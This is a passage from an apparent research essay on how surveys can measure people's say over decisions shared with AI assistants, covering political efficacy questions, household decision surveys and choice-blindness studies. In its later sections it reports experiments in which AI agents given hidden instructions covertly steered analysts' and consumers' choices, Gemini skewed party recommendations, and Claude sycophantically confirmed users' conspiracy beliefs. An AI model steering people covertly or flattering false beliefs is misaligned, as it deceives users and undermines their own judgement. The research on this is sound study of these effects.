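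The lesson applies to any comparison between people with different expectations, including comparisons of one person's answers at two dates. Someone who has dealt with automated refusals for years might say a complaints form gives her "some say", when ten years earlier she would have called it "no say". Researchers can detect that change in standards by repeating the vignettes in each survey. But the vignettes can't correct for mistaken beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks officials read his emails will rate his own say too high relative to the characters', even if he uses the words consistently.

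### Political advice from a chatbot

Some voters already ask AI about politics. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that 13 percent of eligible voters used chatbots for political information around the 2024 general election. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports an American survey from May 2026 in which 15 percent of respondents expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. In most political conversations with AI, users ask for help. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 248,935 user messages and found that 65 percent sought information or an explanation, while 13 percent involved writing or drafting.

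Such help could raise internal efficacy by teaching a person more about an issue, or by making them feel that they understand it because they have just read a clear explanation. Suppose Ana asks her assistant about a proposed rent control law. The assistant picks the four considerations that matter, explains each one and weighs them. She may then agree more strongly that she is good at "understanding and assessing" political issues, although the assistant did most of the assessing.

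Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, found some evidence for this difference in 397 conversations between 152 people and a chatbot that acted as a political tutor. People became more confident that they understood the issue when more of the chatbot's text was explanation, and signs of reflection in their messages accounted for only part of this link. People's mental engagement accounted for all of the link between explanation and knowledge. The team inferred engagement from the kinds of words people used, which is a rough guide to thinking, and did not randomly vary how much the chatbot explained.

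Using an AI assistant does not always make people falsely confident. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 Californian voters either a chatbot or the official voter guide before the November 2024 referendums. Those with the chatbot were 18 percent more accurate on in-depth questions, and about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. A week later, both groups took a similar quiz without help, and their average scores did not differ. So the chatbot helped people answer questions while they had it, but they learned no more from it than the other group did from the guide. As with household bills, a survey should ask separately how well people think they would manage without the assistant.

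Voters can also let an AI system choose a party for them. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. For a slim majority, it recommended a party closer to their views on tax, immigration and climate than the one they had voted for, but for just over 10 percent it recommended a worse match. The match would have improved most for people with little formal education or interest in politics. In Sen's terms, a voter who followed this advice might gain effective freedom while giving up direct control.

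The same advice favored some parties over others in a way few voters could have noticed. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended the left-wing Die Linke or the BSW. Conventional voting-advice websites aren't neutral either. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss site Smartvote showing that seemingly small choices about questions and weights substantially changed the recommendations. But the operators of such sites usually publish their method, whereas Atkinson and Saproza could not determine why Gemini favored some parties.

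### Better letters and the feeling of being heard

AI can also help people address those in power. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares ratings of 417 petitions, about half of them written after the platform added an AI writing tool. Average writing quality rose from 2.73 to 3.43 and persuasiveness from 2.46 to 3.12, but outcomes did not change, possibly because a well-written petition stands out less when most others are well written too. People using the tool could reasonably feel more capable of writing a petition, but they would be wrong to think it more likely to succeed.

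Officials can also use AI for their replies. In *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025), 220 citizens rated government responses, some of them rewritten by a chatbot, on qualities that included the "feeling of being heard". These ratings are a fair test of how a reply is written, but they don't show whether citizens influenced a decision, since a chatbot can make a refusal warmer without changing it.

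Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, show that people can feel more heard without gaining any influence. They gave 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle an AI tool that finds and summarises what members of the public have said at council meetings. The share who agreed that their own voice was heard in local decisions rose from 28 percent before using the tool to 46 percent afterwards, although the tool did not pass their views on to the council. Yan and colleagues suggest that people felt heard because they saw others raise concerns they shared. Belief that public commenters can influence the council barely changed (49 percent before, 51 percent after), which makes sense because the tool gave no information about how councillors voted. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may come from asking people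 the same questions twice.

### Having a say over AI itself

Researchers can ask the external question about AI instead of government. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how much say they have over whether a healthcare provider uses AI in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 53 percent felt they had little or no say, 16 percent some, and 17 percent quite a bit or a great deal. The rest weren't sure. Sixty-three percent wanted more say, and 21 percent were comfortable with what they had.

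The second question helps separate exclusion from willing delegation, since some patients with little say may be happy to let their doctors choose the tools. Pew's published totals don't show how many of the 53 percent feel this way, but researchers could find out by comparing each person's two answers.

Many of the answers can't be based on experience, because 46 percent of adults did not know whether a provider had ever used AI in their care. Groups may also judge how much say they have by different standards. In Pew Research Center data, 60 percent of White adults reported little or no say, compared with 40 to 43 percent of Black, Hispanic and Asian adults. White patients may have less say, or they may expect more, as the Mexican respondents did. Vignettes about patients with different rights to refuse AI would help show which explanation is right.

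Researchers should keep these questions separate from questions about trust in regulators. Pew also found, according to The Next Web, that 67 percent of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. A person who lacks that confidence could still be able to refuse an AI diagnosis.

### Influence or trust in government?

External efficacy and trust are hard to separate. A National Election Study report on new efficacy questions acknowledged "considerable confusion" about the difference from the start. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that in the 2025 survey, 69 percent of people who felt they had a say trusted their national government, compared with 22 percent of those who felt they had none. People may trust a government because it listens to them, or assume it listens because they like it.

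The difference by party support points towards the second explanation. Among people who had backed a governing party, 38 percent felt they had a say, compared with 25 percent of everyone else, although each person's vote counts the same under the rules. One could defend the question as measuring a kind of effective freedom, since the winners are getting more of the policies they chose. But on Pettit's account, their preferences would also have to be decisive, and a voter's agreement with the government does not show that it would respond if she changed her mind.

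The answers do partly reflect real influence. The Swiss report the most say, probably because they vote in frequent national referendums, and the corrected answers from China and Mexico matched what was known about those countries. External efficacy is more useful for comparing very different political systems than for detecting small changes within one. In the 19 countries the OECD surveyed in 2021, 2023 and 2025, the share of people who felt they had a say was 31, 31 and 32 percent. Chatbots became widespread in that period, but we can't tell from the steady figures whether officials began to rely on AI in ways that made them less responsive.

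### What the five test people would say

Political efficacy questions would not distinguish the willing delegator from the dependent delegator. Neither has handed over any political decision, and losing the ability to pay bills doesn't directly affect whether politicians listen. That result is correct for the willing delegator, but it misses what the dependent delegator has lost.

If the nominal decider's AI assistant offers to write to her MP about bus cuts and she approves the letter in two seconds, a survey would count her as having contacted a politician. She may also feel more able to influence public decisions as a result. An interviewer would have to ask her what the letter said to learn whether it expressed her own view.

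If the steered chooser asked a biased chatbot how to vote, his internal efficacy could rise because he would feel better informed. The bias may not change his opinions much. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on universal basic income shifted those views by only 0.034 standard deviations. But a chatbot that matches voters to parties can give a voter a skewed recommendation without changing any of his opinions.

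The excluded person's case shows most clearly why the wording matters. She follows the news and her party is in government, so she might score well on both kinds of efficacy while software rejects every application she makes. This is because the usual questions are about government, but private firms make the decisions that shut her out. A question modelled on Pew's, about how much say she has over whether letting agents use AI to assess her, would fit her situation better. She might well answer "not sure". Researchers should report such answers separately instead of dropping them, since people who don't know that a system is assessing them can hardly object to it.

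Suppose she does find out, and says she has "some say" because the website lets her attach a covering letter. An interviewer could then describe three other applicants rejected by software and ask her to rate how much say each had. Nadia asked a member of staff to look again and got a viewing, Tom complained and received a standard reply, and Pia could find nobody to ask. If she rates Pia's say as higher than her own, then by "some say" she means very little. The interviewer would still be relying on her account of the system, so it would help to ask the agents how many rejected applicants had requested a human review and how often the review changed the decision.

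## Household surveys that ask who makes a decision

Most people have a fair idea of who decides things in their own home, whereas a tenant can only guess how much say she has over a letting agent's software. For decades, survey interviewers have asked people who makes the decisions in their household. The standard questions come from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which provide data on population and health in many countries.

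The core questions cover a woman's own health care, large household purchases, and visits to family or relatives. In Uganda in 2016, according to a brief by WEDGE at the University of Maryland, interviewers asked "Who usually makes decisions about health care for yourself", and the possible answers were the woman, her husband or partner, the two of them jointly, someone else, or "other". Data4Impact's *Participation of women in household decision making index* includes an alternative version that asks who has the "final say" and adds questions about daily purchases and what to cook.

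The DHS Program's *Indicators of Women’s Empowerment* combines the answers into an index, the percentage of married women aged 15 to 49 who make all three decisions alone or jointly with their husbands. The index therefore doesn't count a woman who gladly leaves one of the three decisions to her husband. When an answer is missing, analysts assume that somebody else decides, according to the DHS Program's *Participation in Decision Making*.

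### Deciding alone or deciding together

Researchers also use the answers to count the decisions each woman makes, and they have to choose whether to include joint decisions. Suppose two women give these answers.

| | Health care | Large purchases | Family visits | Alone | Alone or jointly | All three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Alone | Husband | Alone | 2 | 2 | No |
| Grace | Jointly | Jointly | Jointly | 0 | 3 | Yes |

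Rosa looks more empowered if only sole decisions count, and Grace looks more empowered if joint ones count too.

Peterman, Schwab and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring women's decisionmaking*, found that results depend heavily on whether a measure counts only the decisions a woman makes alone or also those she makes jointly. They used data from evaluations of cash and food aid in Ecuador, Uganda and Yemen, which asked about up to nine areas of decision-making. A World Bank blog post on the research reports that women in Ecuador decided alone in an average of 4.5 of the nine areas, and alone or jointly in 7.5. The two counts had a correlation of only 0.31, so they often ranked women differently.

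Whether joint decisions are counted can also change the conclusion about an aid programme. In Uganda, cash payments increased the number of decisions women made alone or jointly by about 0.5, but did not significantly increase the number they made alone. Peterman and colleagues advise against relying only on these indicators to judge a programme's effect on empowerment.

Deciding alone isn't obviously better than deciding with someone else. *Ask me why* (Bernard, Doss and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of herding communities on the border between Kenya and Ethiopia, in which many people in households headed by women said that a disadvantage of being the only head was having nobody to share decisions with. The paper also points out that powerful people may leave decisions to others. A husband who never thinks about dinner, but can safely assume it will suit his tastes, may have more power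 than the wife who decides what to cook. In Sen's terms, he has effective freedom without direct control.

### Why husbands and wives disagree

Researchers can check a person's answers by asking their spouse the same questions. In 2018, pairs of interviewers visited farming couples in the Philippines and questioned husband and wife at the same time, out of each other's hearing. *Lost in Interpretation* (Liaqat, Donald and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on average, 50.2 percent of the 421 couples analysed disagreed about who made a given decision. Women took part in 61 percent of decisions according to the wives, but 46 percent according to the husbands.

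Most of these disagreements were about whether a decision was joint. The husband and wife named different people as the sole decider in only about 8 percent of cases.

Liaqat and colleagues tested several explanations:

- *Spouses may disagree about what makes someone a decision-maker.* Couples were about 20 percentage points more likely to agree on how a decision happened, such as whether there was a conversation and who joined it, than on who made it. A wife may call a decision joint because her husband consulted her, while he calls it his because he had the last word.
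- *They may have different decisions in mind when asked about "major" ones.* If so, they should agree more often about specific activities, but they did not.
- *They may not know what the other decides.* This predicts more agreement about activities they both take part in, but agreement there was 12 to 14 points lower. (One spouse could still have hidden some decisions from the other.)
- *The interviewer's gender may affect the answers.* Women were nearly seven points more likely to say their husbands were involved when speaking to a female interviewer, which is too small an effect to explain the disagreement.

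The first explanation fits best. Ana's household might have the same problem. She calls the menu her decision because she approves it, while her partner might say the assistant decided.

When interviewers asked who would make the final decision if the couple disagreed, the share of couples whose answers matched on major decisions about their land rose from 56 to 78 percent. Part of this increase may come from removing "jointly" as an answer, since spouses with fewer answers to choose from will match more often by chance. Removing it also loses information about consultation, which matters to many couples. Among couples in which the wife had received the land under a government reform, only 56 percent gave matching answers about who had the final say.

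Surveys can also let people describe degrees of influence. In MAGNET's *Unpacking Joint Decision-making* (2023), respondents place their household on a five-step ladder from "you" to "your spouse", then do the same for imaginary couples. In one couple, the husband decides alone to buy something with shared savings, but asks his wife which brand to get and what to pay. The ratings show what people mean by a shared decision, much as vignettes did for political say.

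### Asking about ideals and reasons

Peterman and colleagues asked women two follow-up questions about who had the final say after a recent disagreement, or who would have it if there were one. Women in Ecuador said they would have the final say in six of nine areas, though they usually decided alone in only 4.5. They therefore probably had the final say on some decisions they called joint.

In two of the countries, women also said who would have the final say "in an ideal situation". EMERGE describes a measure that counts the areas in which the actual decider is also the ideal one. If a woman leaves borrowing to her husband and thinks he should handle it, that area counts as a match instead of a loss. This is a clear improvement for anyone who wants to allow for delegation, but the area would also count as a match for a woman who has always believed that wives shouldn't deal with banks.

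Bernard and colleagues asked why a particular person decides. They studied Fulani dairy farmers in northern Senegal, with answers from 502 husbands and 629 wives. Each person said who divided the feed among the milking cows and who decided how to spend the milk money. Interviewers then told five short stories about couples with the same decider as the respondent's household, each giving a different reason, and asked which couple was most like their own. In the stories, the person decides because he or she:

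- makes all the family's decisions;
- contributed the resources, such as the money for the feed;
- is in charge of that activity, while the spouse is in charge of others;
- is the one whom community custom expects to decide;
- knows most about the matter.

Milk yield varied with the reason for control, even when the same spouse decided. Households where the wife controlled the feed because she knew most about it got more milk per cow than households where she controlled it because she made every decision. The pattern for husbands was similar but weaker. These are correlations, and the answers explained only a small part of the differences in milk yield, so they don't show that changing who decides would produce more milk.

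The stories were about as reliable as the usual questions. Men and women gave fairly similar reasons but differed more over who decided. On cattle feed, for example, men were about eight percentage points more likely than women to say the husband decided alone. But male interviewers heard "knows most" less often than female interviewers did, and the order of the questions affected some answers. Bernard and colleagues didn't repeat the questions later to see whether people gave the same answers.

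The stories have a more basic limitation for studying delegation. All five give reasons why one person makes the decision, but none covers whether the other person agreed to that. A wife might leave decisions about feed to her husband because he knows more about cows, or he might use his knowledge as a reason to exclude her.

### A British survey that allowed for delegation

The British government wanted to monitor inequality in how much control people have over their lives, so it funded researchers to design questions for a general household survey. *Measuring Inequality* (Burchardt, Evans and Holder, 2010) divided autonomy into three components, each with its own barriers.

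| Component | Barriers |
|---|---|
| Reflecting on one's own values and goals | Conditioned expectations (another term for adaptive preferences) |
| Making decisions or delegating them | Passivity; coercion |
| A wide range of good options | Structural constraints, such as lack of money; lack of information, advice or support |

They illustrate the scheme with a woman who has no job. She is autonomous if she has thought about it, wants time for her art, and has somebody who will support her. She isn't if a job has never occurred to her because of the norms she grew up with, if her partner forbids her to work, or if she wants to work but can't find anything suitable. All four cases would look the same in employment statistics.

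The second component treats delegation as a way of exercising autonomy. Burchardt and colleagues took this idea partly from the independent living movement, which campaigned for disabled people to receive cash to arrange their own support. Some recipients nominate a relative or an advocate to manage the budget. On this view, these recipients remain autonomous if they keep the right to be fully involved and "to take back control if they wish".

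The team tested draft questions in 34 cognitive interviews, in which people answer survey questions and explain what they thought the questions meant. Some people who shared a home rated their control over life in the household at only five out of ten, because a partner or housemate had equal influence. People also understood "life within the household" in many ways, from housekeeping to who they lived with. The team decided the phrase was too broad and asked about major household expenses instead. One woman gave herself a high score for control over purchases because she made all the decisions, although she could afford very little.

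One man lived on about £50 a week before bills. He said a shortage of money only "sometimes" stopped him from doing things important to him, while people with much more to spend said "often". He preferred volunteering to the pressures of a paid job, but he also lacked the confidence to change his situation. The interviewer learned both of these things by talking to him, but a short questionnaire might have recorded only that he was satisfied.

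The team then put revised questions to 1,071 people in a national survey of Great Britain. They expected a set of general statements about life to form three groups, one for each component. The statements about reflection didn't form a usable group. The team had first tried "My life has shaped itself without me making choices" as a sign of poor reflection, but it grouped with the statements about options. Coercion also formed a separate component instead of being the opposite of active decision-making.

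### The five-question template

Burchardt and colleagues recommend five questions that researchers can adapt to most areas of life:

1. How good is your situation in this area, from "so good it could not be better" to "so bad, it could not be worse"?
2. Who normally takes the decisions? The answers include the respondent, a partner, family or friends, and a professional such as a carer or adviser, alone or jointly.
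3. If you don't decide alone, do your views have equal weight?
4. How important would it be for you to see an improvement?
5. What prevents you from improving things? People respond to a list that includes debt, poor health, pressure from others and not knowing how.

The fifth question was too long to include for each area in the pilot, so the team interpreted combinations of answers to the other four. If someone shares decisions or leaves them to others, and their views aren't given equal weight, they may be subject to coercion. Someone in a poor situation who wants to improve it may face structural constraints. Someone who is in a poor situation or has little say, but doesn't want an improvement, may have conditioned expectations. The same is true of someone who has little say and calls the situation good.

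For major household expenses, 8.4 percent of the sample showed possible coercion and 32.1 percent possible structural constraints. The largest group with possible conditioned expectations, 96 people or 9 percent, had a situation that was "not good" but didn't want to improve it. That figure looks too high. Among people living with others, 62 put their situation in the worst of three bands, and only about one of them saw no need for improvement, so most of the 96 must have given middling answers. Someone who thinks their household finances are all right and has other priorities doesn't necessarily have conditioned expectations.

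### Two people with the same answers

Burchardt and colleagues acknowledge that some of the people whose answers suggested conditioned expectations may have willingly delegated their decisions, and that the pilot could not distinguish willing delegation from conditioned expectations.

Suppose two women both say that their finances are very good, that their husbands make the decisions, that their own views rarely have equal weight, and that they don't need an improvement. One used to manage the money, found it tedious, and asked her husband to take over. The other went from her father's house to her husband's and has never imagined having a say. The template flags both for possible coercion and conditioned expectations, which may be right for the second woman but is wrong for the first.

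Asking who should decide wouldn't help, because both would name their husbands. It might help to ask whether they have ever made these decisions, how the arrangement began, and what would happen if they wanted to change it. But even a full history might not settle the matter, because people can think carefully about a choice and still consider only a narrow range of possibilities.

Burchardt and colleagues consider delegation autonomous only if the person can take control back, but none of the five questions covers this directly. Their separate questions about relationships come closer. One is whether people would feel able to leave a relationship they were unhappy with. Of those who were married or living with a partner, 12 percent answered rarely or never, compared with 4.5 percent of others. A researcher could fill the gap by asking in the same way whether people would feel able to take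 back their household bills.

### Where software goes unrecorded

Four of the five test people could answer "me" when an interviewer asks who normally decides. The willing delegator and the dependent delegator both set up the assistants that pay their bills, the nominal decider approves each request, and the steered chooser picks his own purchases. After that answer, the interviewer would skip the question about equal weight, and all four would appear to be in charge.

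Surveys can also list deciders from outside the household. Burchardt and colleagues added "employer" as an answer to questions about work-life balance, and 7 percent of those who felt they worked too much said their employer alone decided, compared with 1 percent of other workers. Researchers could add AI systems, though they would have to word the option carefully.

Suppose they did, and both delegators named their assistants. The willing delegator could say that her views always carry weight, since she overruled the assistant in March, and that no improvement is needed. The template would correctly record that she had delegated by consent. The dependent delegator would probably give the same answers and be recorded the same way, even though he is unable to use his right to take back control.

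The template works better than the usual question for the excluded person, who does decide where to live. She would say that her housing situation is very bad and that improving it is very important, which the template treats as a sign of structural constraints. She doesn't need to know about the software to give these answers, but if the interviewer then asked what was stopping her, she might choose "shortage of money" from the list.

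## Whether people notice an AI's influence on their choices

The flat hunter who blames a lack of money is wrong about a cause she could not have seen. People can also be wrong about causes much closer to them, such as what made them pick one thing over another. Most of the measures described so far depend on people knowing both kinds of cause.

### Explaining a choice after making it

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, is the classic argument that people often don't observe the causes of their choices. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected them.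 Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer a plausible cause for their choices, much as an onlooker would, so they tend to be right only when the real cause is plausible.

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the face they had rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps and often explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down, an effect known as choice blindness.

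Both experiments involved choices that hardly mattered, and the shoppers were comparing identical stockings, so there was no good reason for them to find. People can also notice more with help. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment in 2013, an interviewer first guided some participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen, and those participants detected 80 percent of the swaps. That kind of interview would take too long for most surveys.

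Expertise doesn't necessarily help people notice what influences their judgement. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. Estate agents with years of experience relied on those prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

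Unlike a shelf or an asking price, an AI assistant gives reasons for what it suggests. If Ana's assistant recommends a kettle because it is quiet, she can sincerely give quietness as her reason for choosing it, and it may be a good reason. But she may not know whether she would have cared about noise if the assistant hadn't mentioned it.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested this kind of influence on professionals. They asked 50 people experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, to analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. A fictional farming cooperative wanted to know whether to expand or discontinue an advisory service, and its board would expand the service only if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent.

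Each analyst had to make four decisions before reaching a recommendation, each between two defensible options. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour each time. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without misrepresenting the data, and to concede if the evidence clearly went against it.

Participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The rates for each decision come from 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a sensational but detailed Chinese news report.

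| Decision | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes after enrolment, or levels adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

The 86 percent includes analysts who would have chosen the same option anyway. To account for them, the researchers compared how often analysts picked an option when the agent favoured it with how often they picked it when the agent favoured the other one. The averages were about 86 and 14 percent, so the agent's preference changed the probability of a choice by 72 percentage points.

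Many analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent gave its view first in 77 percent of decisions, and in 39 percent the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But the agent also influenced people who had a view. In the 38 cases where an analyst stated a preference first, 60 percent switched if the agent disagreed and 6 percent switched if it agreed. One man spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. When the agent argued for something different on two of the decisions, he told it to use its own recommendation.

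The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Fifty-four percent of analysts recommended expansion when the agent favoured it, and 36 percent when the agent opposed it. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time if the agent had no effect, so the result was not statistically significant. However, each earlier decision could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore reject the agent's final advice and still reach a conclusion that the agent had largely shaped.

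### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts then filled in a questionnaire without access to their chat logs. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked why they had picked each option, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

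That last figure doesn't prove that the analysts who left the agent out had forgotten it or would have denied its influence. People who have to justify a method give the arguments for it, and "the agent suggested it" isn't one of them. Scientists do the same when they defend ideas they first heard from colleagues. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or simply went along.

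Confidence ratings didn't reveal the influence either. Analysts who followed the agent on all four decisions rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 for those who departed from it at least once. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. That seems right, and would be true even if everyone answered honestly.

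It is less clear that the analysts lost any agency. Someone who doesn't mind which of two sound methods to use loses little by taking a suggestion. The agent also seems to have improved the work. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (凤凰网, 2026) reports serious flaws in 6 percent of the analyses done with the agent, compared with 55 percent of those done without AI. The comparison is weak because only 11 people worked without AI, and they had chosen to do so. Still, an analyst who mainly wanted a competent answer may have gained effective freedom while giving up direct control.

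The loss may be greater for whoever relies on the analysts to think independently. When the researchers gave the agent no preference, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. A board that consulted ten analysts might take their agreement as ten separate judgements when it mostly reflected one model's default choices.

The experiment used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third of the analysts had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. Most importantly, they told the agent to argue for one side, so the 86 percent may not apply to an assistant with no such instruction. Experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, but a study of 50 people could easily miss such differences.

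### When the adviser has a hidden aim

The agent in that experiment was honest, and neither option was a mistake. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a harsher test by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. The 233 participants rated options for ordinary problems, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and these advisers made the odds that people would prefer it roughly five to eight times as high.

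For the financial problems, 87 and 79 percent of people called the two kinds of steering adviser helpful, compared with 97.5 percent for a neutral one. For the emotional problems, the figures were 87 and 76 percent for the steering advisers and 87 percent for the neutral one. The ratings therefore reflected the steering to some extent, at least across whole groups. But a researcher who saw only the 79 percent would probably consider it a good result, and someone like the steered chooser has no neutral adviser to compare with his own.

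Even when nobody is steering them, people have trouble noticing an AI's effect on their results if they can't see what they missed. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes an experiment in which AI agents bargained for people. Those with a weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals about as fair, at 4.06 on average against 4.05 for those with a stronger model. Of 28 people who had used both models in different rounds, 11 preferred the round with the weaker one.

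### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Researchers can look for an AI's influence in people's conversations with it instead of asking them about it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

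Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It could pressure her into ranking economic growth above nature when that isn't her own view, which would distort her value judgement. Or she could know the facts and what she values, ask the AI to write her public comment because she is short of time, and send one that misstates her position.

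This definition concerns what happens to a person in a situation. A loss of skill counts as disempowerment only if it affects the person's ability to see things accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars doesn't count if you have GPS. The dependent delegator might therefore not count as disempowered while his bills are paid as he would wish. The excluded person has no conversation to analyse.

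Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because transcripts seldom show what someone values. A good doctor also has the potential to disempower patients, but acts in their interest. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The team also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs.

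| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column includes conversations with moderate potential, so it isn't a subset of the one before. About 1,140 conversations in the sample involved severe distortion of beliefs. The most common mechanism was agreement. In some conversations, Claude "confirmed" that a user was the target of a conspiracy, while the user produced ever more elaborate evidence. In others, it wrote romantic messages that people seemed to send word for word before coming back for more.

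Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those on health, and under 1 percent of those on software, which made up roughly 40 percent of use. An overall average would therefore be a poor estimate for someone who mainly asks Claude about their marriage.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy agreement that does them no good, or may really want to defer. The proportion of rated conversations with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any particular model, because the kinds of people who leave ratings, or their trust in AI, may have changed.

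A rating of high potential can also describe willing delegation, since a conversation counts as severe for actions if the user "outsources many decisions and actions across domains". Sharma and colleagues stress that deference isn't disempowerment in itself. Accuracy is also a concern because the rates are so low. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this measure would still count confusing "moderate" with "severe" as agreement. The signs of actual harm are more convincing, and probably an undercount, since people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

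### Interviews and usage logs

People's accounts of how they use AI can differ from usage logs, just as wives and husbands often disagree about who made a decision. For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025), an AI system interviewed 1,250 professionals about their work. Sixty-five percent described AI's main role as augmentation, meaning they worked on tasks together with it, and 35 percent as automation, meaning it did tasks for them. In an earlier analysis of conversations with Claude, Anthropic had classified 47 percent of tasks as augmentation and 49 percent as automation.

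The first pair of figures counts people and the second counts tasks, so the difference between them does not show that people exaggerate their own part. Suppose 65 people only collaborate with AI and bring it four tasks each, while 35 people only automate and bring it eight each. The log would contain 260 collaborative tasks and 280 automated ones, so augmentation would make up 48 percent of tasks, even though all 100 people had described their use correctly.

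Anthropic gives other innocent explanations. The interviewees weren't the same people as the users in the logs, and may have used other companies' AI for some of their work. People may also revise a draft after they leave the chat, so the logs can mislead too, by making the work look more automated than it was.

The professionals may also have played down how much AI does, since 69% of them mentioned a social stigma around using it at work. Or they may honestly believe the work was more collaborative than it was. Researchers would need interviews, logs and finished work from the same people to tell these explanations apart.

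Some interviewees were frank about AI's role in specific pieces of work. All 125 people in creative jobs wanted to stay in control of what they made, but one artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician hated to admit that a plugin had most of the control. Nobody checked these estimates, but they show that people don't always claim most of the credit.

### Which answers to trust

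People seem to report what they did much more accurately than what caused them to do it. The analysts remembered most of their choices soon after making them, so people's answers about whether they recently used an AI, and what they then chose, are reasonably reliable. The nominal decider could truthfully report that she approved a renewal, but if asked why, she might repeat the assistant's explanation without having weighed it.

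People can more easily report that they used an AI than how much it influenced them, because the influence depends on what they would have done otherwise. Ana can't observe what she would have eaten if she had planned the week's dinners herself. A researcher could estimate the effect by randomly varying what the assistant favours, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did. If half the households in a study had an assistant that favoured fish and the other half had one that favoured beans, the difference in what the two groups ate would show the assistant's influence, even if every household said it had simply chosen what it liked.

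The best time to record people's intentions is before the assistant makes a suggestion. The researchers could tell that analysts had changed their minds only because those analysts had already stated a preference, which could be compared with their final choice. Such changes aren't necessarily bad, since good advice should sometimes change people's minds.

Later regret is useful evidence because it shows how the person judges the decision. Some users sent messages Claude had written and then said things like "it wasn't me". But people also regret sound decisions that turned out badly, and someone who never learns that a commission determined his options has no reason to regret them. Expressed regret is a good reason to look into a particular handover, but a lack of regret is very weak evidence that the person was in control.

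## Survey questions for decisions shared with AI systems

The usual survey question, who decides, is about an act, and people can report acts fairly well. But it covers only the last in a series of acts, and an AI assistant may leave only that one to its user.

### Why "an AI system" is not enough as an extra answer

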